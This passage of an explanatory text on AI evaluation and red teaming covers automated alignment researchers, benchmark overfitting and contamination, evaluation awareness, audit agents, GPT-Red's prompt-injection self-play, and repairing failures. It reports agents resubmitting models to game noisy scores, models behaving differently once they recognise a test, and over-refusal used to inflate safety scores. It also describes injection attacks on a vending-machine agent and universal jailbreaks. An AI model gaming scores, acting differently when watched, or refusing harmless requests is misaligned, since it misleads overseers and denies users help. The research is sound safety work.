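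The low scores on the new test are weaker evidence of overfitting, since its constraints may be harder. In mathematics, the team traced part of the problem to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models kept using it on the unseen test, where it disrupted their working and caused scoring errors. On the unseen programming test, the 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 12.2 after SFT to 21.6 in the final version, while the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 11.5 to 7.4.

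### Researchers that optimize against tests

A program that tries hundreds of training methods optimizes against a test much harder than a human team does. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of such programs, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of unwanted behavior in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

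Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores and tried again. Agents could not train on a stronger model's answers or use any benchmark data. Another model read their code to enforce these rules.

The team gave each test a separate role. For each failure, the agents tried to raise the score on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The team hid one more benchmark from them. A capability check covered general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval). The last test was Petri, an open-source tool in which one model holds simulated conversations with another to find misbehavior.

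For each optimized benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 a method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these percentages across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is 32%. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the score is zero.

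Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method that passed the capability check:

| Failure | Unwanted behavior | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
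| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

These are development scores, each the best of between 44 and 221 attempts. The hidden benchmarks provide better evidence, and on all ten the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so it was no longer an untouched test for those methods. Petri was still untouched because nobody had used it for selection. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the chosen methods reduced the unwanted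 behavior in almost every case, both in the original models and in models up to 4.7 times larger. However, a Claude model was both auditor and judge, and Claude models had also designed the methods, so the final test could miss some of the same problems the designers missed.

#### One benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues repeated the search, optimizing for a single prompt injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks not used in the search, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second.

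They then ran three larger searches on jailbreaks, each using a different benchmark, and trained and scored 453 methods. Every search improved scores on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on the other tests was within 0.03 of zero. Keeping the test questions secret from the agents did not prevent this overfitting. Requiring progress on several different benchmarks worked better, presumably because fewer superficial tricks work on all of them.

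Over-refusal was again the easy way to get a high score. In the search on HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model scored ten kinds of safety problem together, and 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed this check.

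A higher development score did not always mean a better result with Petri. For deception, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1 on Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer. This was worse than the untrained model's 7.5. A method from the middle scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell whether further optimization had no benefit or brought gains too small to measure.

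#### Damage the capability check missed

A method failed the capability check only if the trained model's 95% interval on a benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check could rule out only large drops, although Anthropic's summary of the study describes the fixes as working without degrading capabilities. The trained and untrained models answered the same questions, so comparing their results question by question would probably have caught smaller drops.

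Selecting the best of many noisy scores can reward luck, and agents also tried to exploit this. Monitoring found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 runs, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a winner.

#### The comparison with people

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals closed 20%. The difference is much smaller between the best proposals, with the agents' best method doing 20% better than the best human one.

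The people had one attempt, while the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading companies might have had better resources and stronger incentives. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that agents can find promising methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher, when people have already built good tests.

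#### A trial on Claude Opus 4.8

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had been through some supervised training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, and had to reduce all ten failures at once without increasing over-refusal or the model's awareness of being tested. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

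Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, so Petri served as a development test rather than a final one, and 65% is the best of many attempts. The trial measured only ten failures, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive RL on other tasks. The result suggests that a little well-chosen data can fix much of what an audit measures, but it does not show that such data can replace the rest of the training.

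### Faulty and contaminated tests

A held-out test is also unreliable if its answer key is wrong or the model has already seen the answers. Both happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. In each problem, the model must fix a bug from its description, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In 2024, OpenAI had tried to make the set reliable by having three experts review every problem.

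*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was that the hidden tests required details missing from the problem description. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

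That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved everything except these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Further gains could therefore come largely from knowing the unstated details. Some models did know them, as OpenAI found when it had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description.

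OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the set were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

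The faults in SWE-bench Pro could lower or raise scores, since some tests rejected correct work and others checked too little to catch incomplete repairs. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

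Comparing two checkpoints on a flawed test can still be useful if the flaws affect both equally. But if the new checkpoint was trained on more recent web text that includes the test's solutions, the comparison is misleading too.

### Models that recognize a test

Even a sound and secret test may mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently because of that. The ability to recognize tests is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest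 model in each company's family did best.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, and don't show that a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. The real records came from public collections, which may differ from a company's actual traffic. All the models judged records written by Claude models to be more like real use.

Newer measurements suggest that models often recognize when they are being tested, and that this is becoming more common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (November 2026), cheema discussed figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal states during simulated audits and found signs in 43% of conversations that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not say whether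 this awareness made the model behave better or worse. OpenAI likewise reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within a few months.

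The effect on behavior varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, using a task that tempted models to cheat. When one added sentence told the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed (57% to 53%). Anthropic found only modest effects in Opus 4.8, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open models in which adding or removing statements about being tested hardly changed the answers.

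Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a safety test about respecting warnings and in similar real programming sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

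The purpose the models inferred for the test seems to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. The test cases and real sessions matched only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

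Models' ability to recognize tests weakens comparisons between checkpoints as well as predictions about real use. If failures fall from 30 to 20 on the same 500 cases, the new checkpoint may behave better, or it may recognize more of the cases as tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the second possibility about training that OpenAI used to reduce covert misbehavior, because the training also made models more aware of their situation. In their trial on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected checkpoints whose awareness rose. This is a partial safeguard, because developers may not detect awareness that the model doesn't express. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

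## Red teaming by people and by models

Evaluators choose their cases before testing starts, while red teamers choose each new case based on the model's last answer and keep going until the model fails. This lets red teamers find failures that no fixed test covers.

### What 300 clean results leave open

Suppose a checkpoint passes all 300 cases in a random sample of ordinary requests. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. For a rate of 1%, that is 0.049, so a model that fails one request in a hundred would still pass the whole test about one time in twenty. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean results is

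$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 300 cases in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 1%. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day could fail 10,000 times. To lower the limit to one in a million, evaluators would need about three million cases without a failure.

A red teamer who knows where to look may find such a failure in an afternoon. The usual measure of the search is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the model fail. It depends on the attacker's skill, on how many tries the attacker gets, and on how the team counts. If a single attempt works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is

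$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Two teams could correctly report different attack success rates for the same model, such as 5% per attempt and 92% per scenario. The OpenAI paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures in different experiments.

### How a campaign works

A red-teaming campaign starts with a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change. Suppose a shop uses a model to read its email and write its invoices. The threat model might assume an outsider who can email the shop but can't alter the shop's instructions to the model, and who wants an invoice for 17 items at 6 dollars each to come to less than 102 dollars. If the threat model allowed changes to the instructions, a tester could rewrite them to state a lower price and report a failure that no outsider could cause.

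Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that much published research addresses poorly chosen problems. They want testers to check clear product safety specifications before abstract ethical principles, imitate what real attackers might do, and test the whole system as well as the model. A deployed system can detect and ban malicious users, for example, and a shop's accounting software might recalculate every total before an invoice goes out. But connecting a model to email also gives attackers openings that they wouldn't have in a chat window.

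The team also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. In *STAR* (2024), raters filled in a form on whether the chatbot had broken one specific written rule. They chose one of four answers, from "definitely" broke it to "definitely" did not, gave a short reason, and could tick a box if they were unsure. The form included a reminder to judge only the chatbot, not the user, so a sensible refusal of a vile request would not count as a failure.

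For each finding, testers should record the exact checkpoint and settings, the model's instructions, the tester's goal and the whole conversation. Without the checkpoint, nobody can tell later whether a repair worked or the second test used a different version. Testers should also rate the severity of each failure, meaning how much harm it could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and how much skill it takes to cause the failure. An invoice that is two dollars short is less severe than a customer list sent to a stranger, even if the invoice error is far more common.

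Because models usually sample their answers at random, testers then repeat the attack. If it works in 7 of 20 repeats, the estimated rate for that input is 35%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 59%. An attack that doesn't work again may still be real, since one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers also change the names, numbers and wording to learn whether they have found one odd input or a general weakness. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a similar routine in which it reproduces jailbreaks that people report, mitigates them and tests again. The mitigation may be new training data, a filter outside the model, or both.

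### Crowdworkers and model-written tests

In 2022 most red teamers were people without special training. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. They compared three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types: a plain language model, one with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that used rejection sampling, and one trained with RL on human feedback. Larger RL models were harder to attack successfully, while the other three types showed no trend with size.

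The team grouped the attacks by theme to see where the models were weakest. According to a memo from Anthropic, red teamers judged their attacks about misinformation more successful than those about digital piracy. Because they rated their own attacks, the difference could partly reflect how they defined success for each topic.

Writing attacks by hand is slow, so Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind automated it in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier labeled each answer as offensive or not. They tried four ways of generating the questions.

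1. The attacking model continued a list headed "List of questions to ask someone". It produced half a million different questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, which made 18,444 failures.
2. The team put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples. They chose a question with probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with $r = 0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be an example as one with $r = 0.1$.
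3. They fine-tuned the attacking model on the questions that had worked.
4. They trained it further with RL, using a reward of $-\ln(1-r)$, which is 0.7 for $r = 0.5$ and 4.6 for $r = 0.99$.

More than 40% of the questions found with RL drew an offensive reply, compared with 3.7% of the earlier questions. The chatbot was the same in both tests, so the increase came entirely from the search for questions. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot would fail in deployment, because real users don't send either set of questions.

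The RL attacker had also become repetitive. In the run with the highest success rate, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model made the questions more varied but lowered the success rate. At that setting, the questions were about as effective and varied as a set written by paid human adversaries. People and models still wrote different kinds of questions. Of the human questions, 36% were offensive themselves, compared with at most 19% of the RL attacker's and 2.3% of those from the simple list.

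Perez and colleagues also found replies that repeated private training data or gave out real phone numbers as the chatbot's own. They warned that the attacking model's biases limit which topics it covers, and that a classifier can miss whole kinds of harm. Human reviewers see only the answers the classifier flags, so they can't catch the harmful ones it misses.

Later work confirmed that the choice of tester affects the results. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) had a model write attacks as invented people. When the personas were expert red teamers, 16% of attacks succeeded, a rate about 45% higher than that of an existing automated method. Personas of ordinary users gave more varied prompts than the existing method but a lower success rate. The second result may be more useful to a team that worries about what ordinary users will run into.

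### Experts and government institutes

A crowdworker can recognize an insult but usually can't tell whether instructions for a cyberattack would work, so developers also use specialists, including some from governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a defense system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued testing afterwards.

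The testers had far more access than an outside attacker would. Anthropic gave them versions of the models with no, partial and full protection, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it to harder ones. They also received documents on the design of the defenses, a list of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as they worked. This access makes their successes less representative of what criminals can do today, but it also makes the search for weaknesses more effective, and a failure that only an insider can find today may later become public knowledge.

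The institutes found several ways past the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, methods that work for many different harmful requests. One universal jailbreak was enough to make Anthropic restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. The company gives no attack success rates in its account, but it hardly needed them for that decision.

A failed search for jailbreaks shows only that particular testers, with the methods and access they had, didn't find one. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 3,000 hours red teaming a prototype of these classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The government teams later found universal jailbreaks in other versions. The two results don't contradict each other, because the versions and the testers' access differed.

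Anthropic sees specialist outside teams as a complement to public bug bounties, which reward anyone who reports a weakness. Bounties bring in many varied reports, while a specialist team that works with a developer for months can find subtler faults. Even if outside testing finds more faults, that doesn't settle whether it should be required before release.

### Audit agents

An audit agent automates a longer kind of search, in which the tester builds a whole situation around the model. Chen and colleagues' final test used a tool of this kind called Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A person writes a short scenario, such as a company that asks its assistant to hide a safety problem. The agent plays the people in the scenario, makes up the emails and files the model tries to open, and can change course in response to the model's actions. A judge model then scores the transcript.

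This makes it easy to explore a new worry, because a researcher has to write only a few sentences. The weak point is again evaluation awareness. Anthropic's second version, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios, along with changes meant to make scenarios harder to recognize as tests. In March the company described a metric called the "realism win rate", based on how hard it is to tell an audit from a real session, and tested whether giving the agent resources from real deployments improved that rate.

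An audit that finds nothing may mean that the model is safe or that the agent searched badly. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by testing the agent on models with known faults. AuditBench, also from Anthropic, is a set of 56 models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviors. If an agent finds the hidden behavior in only half of these models, its failure to find a problem in a new model is weak evidence that the model is safe. Implanted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident in training, so even an agent that finds every implanted fault may miss accidental ones.

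### Ordinary questions that break a model's character

Most automated attackers search for individual prompts, and the ones that succeed are often so peculiar that no user would type them. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship program, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead searched for ordinary categories of question in which a model often violates its intended character. An example of a category is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They defined the intended character by 12 principles, for example that the assistant should not be sexist or encourage crime.

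Categories matter because a random test can easily miss a rare kind of request that the model often gets wrong. Suppose one request in 100,000 falls into some category and the model fails on half of those. A service with ten million requests a day would receive 100 of them daily, and the model would fail on 50. A random test of 300 requests would have a 0.3% chance of including at least one.

To build the search, the team collected 1.4 million public user queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe ten attributes of each, such as its topic, tone or language. They fine-tuned one small model to write realistic categories and another to write realistic questions within a category. For each principle, they trained a reward model on comparisons of which exchange violated it more. Unlike most reward models, these give higher scores to worse answers. To score a category, the team sampled 16 questions,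 collected the target model's answers and averaged the scores.

They searched in two ways. In the first, they trained the category writer with RL to propose categories that score badly, and kept the question writer fixed so that the questions would stay natural. In the second, they took the five worst exchanges found so far, had Claude summarize what the questions had in common, and sampled new questions from that category, from parts of it and from random categories. They then repeated the process with the new worst five.

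Both methods beat random sampling of categories in every setting, with the same budget of 102,400 questions to the target model. For Llama 3.1 8B and the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the highest-scoring category from random sampling averaged 2.87, compared with 11.7 for RL and 10.9 for the second method. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 9 between two exchanges means that a judge would almost always call the higher-scoring one worse. The second method usually found bad categories sooner than RL but settled at slightly lower scores.

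Without further guidance, the searches often turned up users who were plainly asking for bad behavior. The team therefore added a filter that gave such questions the minimum score. The remaining findings are stranger:

- GPT-4.1 Mini, asked for a list of useful items for surviving in prison, often included illegal weapons.
- Claude Opus 4.1, asked for ten business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal, often suggested serious crimes such as insurance fraud.
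- Claude Sonnet 4, asked for funny names for women's courses, produced sexist stereotypes.
- Llama 3.1 8B, asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years, often predicted that AI would rule humanity.

In the last case, the combination of topic, language and list format made the failure much more likely. Rahn and colleagues suspect that models learn such accidental links from separate batches of post-training data. If so, someone who checked each batch of demonstrations on its own would probably miss the problem.

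Like any optimization against a learned score, the search may find exchanges that the reward model overrates, though the published examples are clearly bad when read. A high average score does not show how often the model fails, and the team did not measure how much real traffic falls into each category. Developers who have such traffic could measure this and use the result to estimate harm.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

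In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. Its main task is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that conflict with what the developer or user wants. An indirect injection is placed in material the target model reads while working, such as a web page or email. A direct injection appears in the conversation and tries to override instructions with higher priority.

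Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used self-play, in which an attacker and defenders trained against each other.

1. The system chose a task for a defender, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a goal for the attack, such as making the defender send out simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red tried out attacks on the defender, saw how it responded, revised them and submitted a final version. Only this version counted.
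3. Programs and judge models checked that the attack obeyed the rules. An invalid attack earned a reward of 0.
4. The defender continued its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earned one if it resisted and also completed the original task.
6. RL updated both models.

The second half of the defender's reward keeps the defender useful. In the invoice example, a defender that refused to read any email would be safe from injection but would earn no reward, because it had not written an invoice for 102 dollars. The rules in the third step keep the attacker realistic. GPT-Red could change a single tool response or a few unprotected files, but not the system's instructions, and it had a limited number of tries.

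Training against one defender often made the attacker settle on a narrow set of tricks, much as the DeepMind attacker had settled on "invisible". OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. When the team trained an early attacker against nine of them, attacks that beat one often failed against another, which suggests that it had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. In smaller experiments, defenders trained by self-play became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker. As training went on, the attacker also got better at beating almost every version of the defender, not only the latest one.

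The company used about as much computation to train GPT-Red as it did for the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and calls this the largest safety training run ever documented.

### GPT-Red against human testers

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition, which GPT-Red had not trained on, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

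Part of this gap comes from practicing on the defender. GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack for each scenario, and much better when it could try attacks on the defender and revise them. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that this result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at red teaming in general, because people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't produce. The competition fixed the scenarios in advance, so it didn't test the ability to come up with new ones.

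OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. In another test, with ten data-theft scenarios against a programming agent, GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled.

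### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks as training prompts in the RL stage of GPT-5.6. Red teaming used this way supplies training data continuously, instead of ending in a report as a traditional campaign does. OpenAI had already trained earlier models on attacks from weaker attackers, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

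The results for GPT-5.6 vary widely with the attacks that OpenAI used.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | below 4% |
| Planted text that imitates the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks, task sets and a whole field of use kept out of training | 11% to under 50% |

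The fourth row is a large improvement, since the same kind of attack had succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. For the last row, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also reserved for testing one dataset from each field and all programming work with tools. Some of these failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say affect all their tests. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports a similar figure for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% of which worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6.

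An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even at the low rates. At 0.05% per attempt, 2,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At 4%, 50 attempts would have an 87% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because successes tend to cluster where a model is weak. OpenAI notes that the test behind the third row overstates the danger from real attackers, because it left out protections used when the model is deployed.

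A model can resist injection by ignoring much of what it reads or by refusing to act, so OpenAI tested general capabilities and designed tests for over-refusal. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and concludes that the gains came from resisting malicious instructions, not from refusing legitimate requests. As with Chen and colleagues' capability check, how well the tests support that conclusion depends on how small a loss they could detect.

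### Resistance to a new attacker

All these figures come from OpenAI, which built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results look very promising. Her comment is an informed opinion on the method and does not independently confirm the figures.

The 0.05% failure rate was also measured against an attacker that GPT-5.6 had faced in training. Wallace and colleagues explain that models trained on a limited set of attacks can overfit to them and remain vulnerable to an opponent who adapts. The variety of GPT-Red's attacks should reduce this problem, and the held-out results show that some of the resistance carries over, though with a much higher failure rate. The human attackers wrote their attacks in 2025 and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6, so the model's perfect score on those attacks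 is weak evidence about future human attackers, who would be a harder test if they had time to study it.

GPT-Red also has known gaps. It had less training in attacks that use images or develop over several turns, and in jailbreaks that seek prohibited content. MIT Technology Review reports that it is still poor at the back-and-forth conversations that human attackers manage easily. Outsiders can also make the same discoveries independently. Around the same time, a separate team found an attack very similar to the imitation of a model's reasoning, and their work became part of a winning entry in an OpenAI hackathon.

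For GPT-5.6, OpenAI still used human experts and outside testers alongside its automated search, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks. It has also started to combine human and automated red teaming by giving GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asking for all its variations. The model can then find the most effective versions of a kind of attack it had not produced on its own. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, considers it much more persistent than people at this task.

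## Turning a discovered failure into training data

OpenAI could keep training GPT-5.6 on new attacks because GPT-Red kept producing them. But most failures are found one at a time, like the conversation in which a model wrote an invoice for 17 items at 6 dollars each and gave the total as 112. A model trained on this conversation alone might learn only that this invoice comes to 102. To fix the underlying weakness, developers have to find its cause, build a set of related cases, and make sure that the new training doesn't make the model worse at something else.

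### Finding the cause

Several faults could produce the same wrong invoice, and each needs a different repair. If the model gets 17 times 6 wrong even when nobody suggests an answer, it needs to learn arithmetic, and training it to stick to its answers would only make it repeat its mistakes when users correct it. If it gets the product right on its own but gives in when the user suggests a wrong one, developers can replay the conversation on earlier checkpoints to find out when this began. Olmo 3 gave in far more often after DPO than before it, so its developers would probably do better to change the preference pairs than to add demonstrations afterwards. The model might also reject false figures in conversation but copy them into documents, because its training data contained no document requests with wrong figures. The obvious repair would then be to add examples of such requests.

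Developers can test an explanation for a failure by changing the suspected cause and retraining. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe this as part of Anthropic's standard process. For example, if they suspect that one RL environment (a set of tasks with its own tools and scoring) causes a problem, they train with and without it.

### From one conversation to a family of cases

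*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent from Anthropic's fellowship program that automates most of the work of repairing a failure. The agent takes one example of unwanted behavior, generates related cases and fine-tunes the model on them.

A3 begins by describing how the example triggers the failure. Each description, called a hypothesis, defines a category of requests that should cause the same kind of failure. A new hypothesis can differ from an existing one by at most two changes, in topic or structure. Before proposing one, the agent looks at how often the model failed on each earlier hypothesis and how often the model refused harmless requests, so it can focus on areas where the model is weak.

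In the invoice example, developers might first hypothesize that the model copies a wrong total into a document when the user supplies it. They could then change the topic to a letter with a wrong date, or change the structure so that the user argues for ten turns before asking for the invoice. To change both, they could test a user who claims to be an accountant and argues at length for a wrong percentage on a tax form. Because the steps are small, developers can see roughly where the failure stops.

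A3 wrote 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each hypothesis. It ran for ten iterations on each kind of failure, with five or six hypotheses per iteration, so it produced at least 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests for each kind of failure. It then used 70% of the hypotheses for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final test. The validation requests resembled the training requests, while the final test used hypotheses that differed clearly from the rest, such as the most complicated ones.

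The final test has to use different hypotheses from those used in training, because a model trained on 17 times 6 will probably handle 18 times 7. A team fixing the invoice failure could train on invoices and letters and keep every tax form for the final test.

### Cases where the user is right

A model could pass all the tests above by never changing its answer, so developers also write harmless counterparts that look like the harmful cases but call for the opposite response. A3 made them by replacing the harmful part of each request. For sycophancy, it wrote conversations in which the assistant's first answer was wrong and the user pointed out the mistake.

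The multiplication example needs at least two such counterparts. In one, the assistant has said that 17 times 6 is 112 and the user objects that it is 102. The model should check, agree and correct itself, but it will fail to do so if it has learned to reject objections. In the other, the user wants an invoice for 17 items at 6 dollars each plus 10 dollars for shipping. The correct total is 112, and a model that has learned to avoid the number 112 will get it wrong.

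Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, measured the effect of leaving out counterparts. They had two small models debate trivia questions and recorded alternative replies at each turn as branches of a tree. A reply earned one point if its answer was correct and one for every correct answer further along its branch. Two alternative replies with different scores made a preference pair. The team then fine-tuned models on the preferred replies and applied DPO, using only pairs that taught models to resist persuasion, only pairs that taught them to accept it, or equal numbers of both. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on new debates.

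| Llama 3.1 70B | User argues for a wrong answer | User argues for the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Trained on both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

In these tests, another model played the user. Training a model only to resist almost destroyed its ability to accept a correction and didn't help it keep its correct answers. Results varied widely between runs because some produced a model that refused to answer at all.

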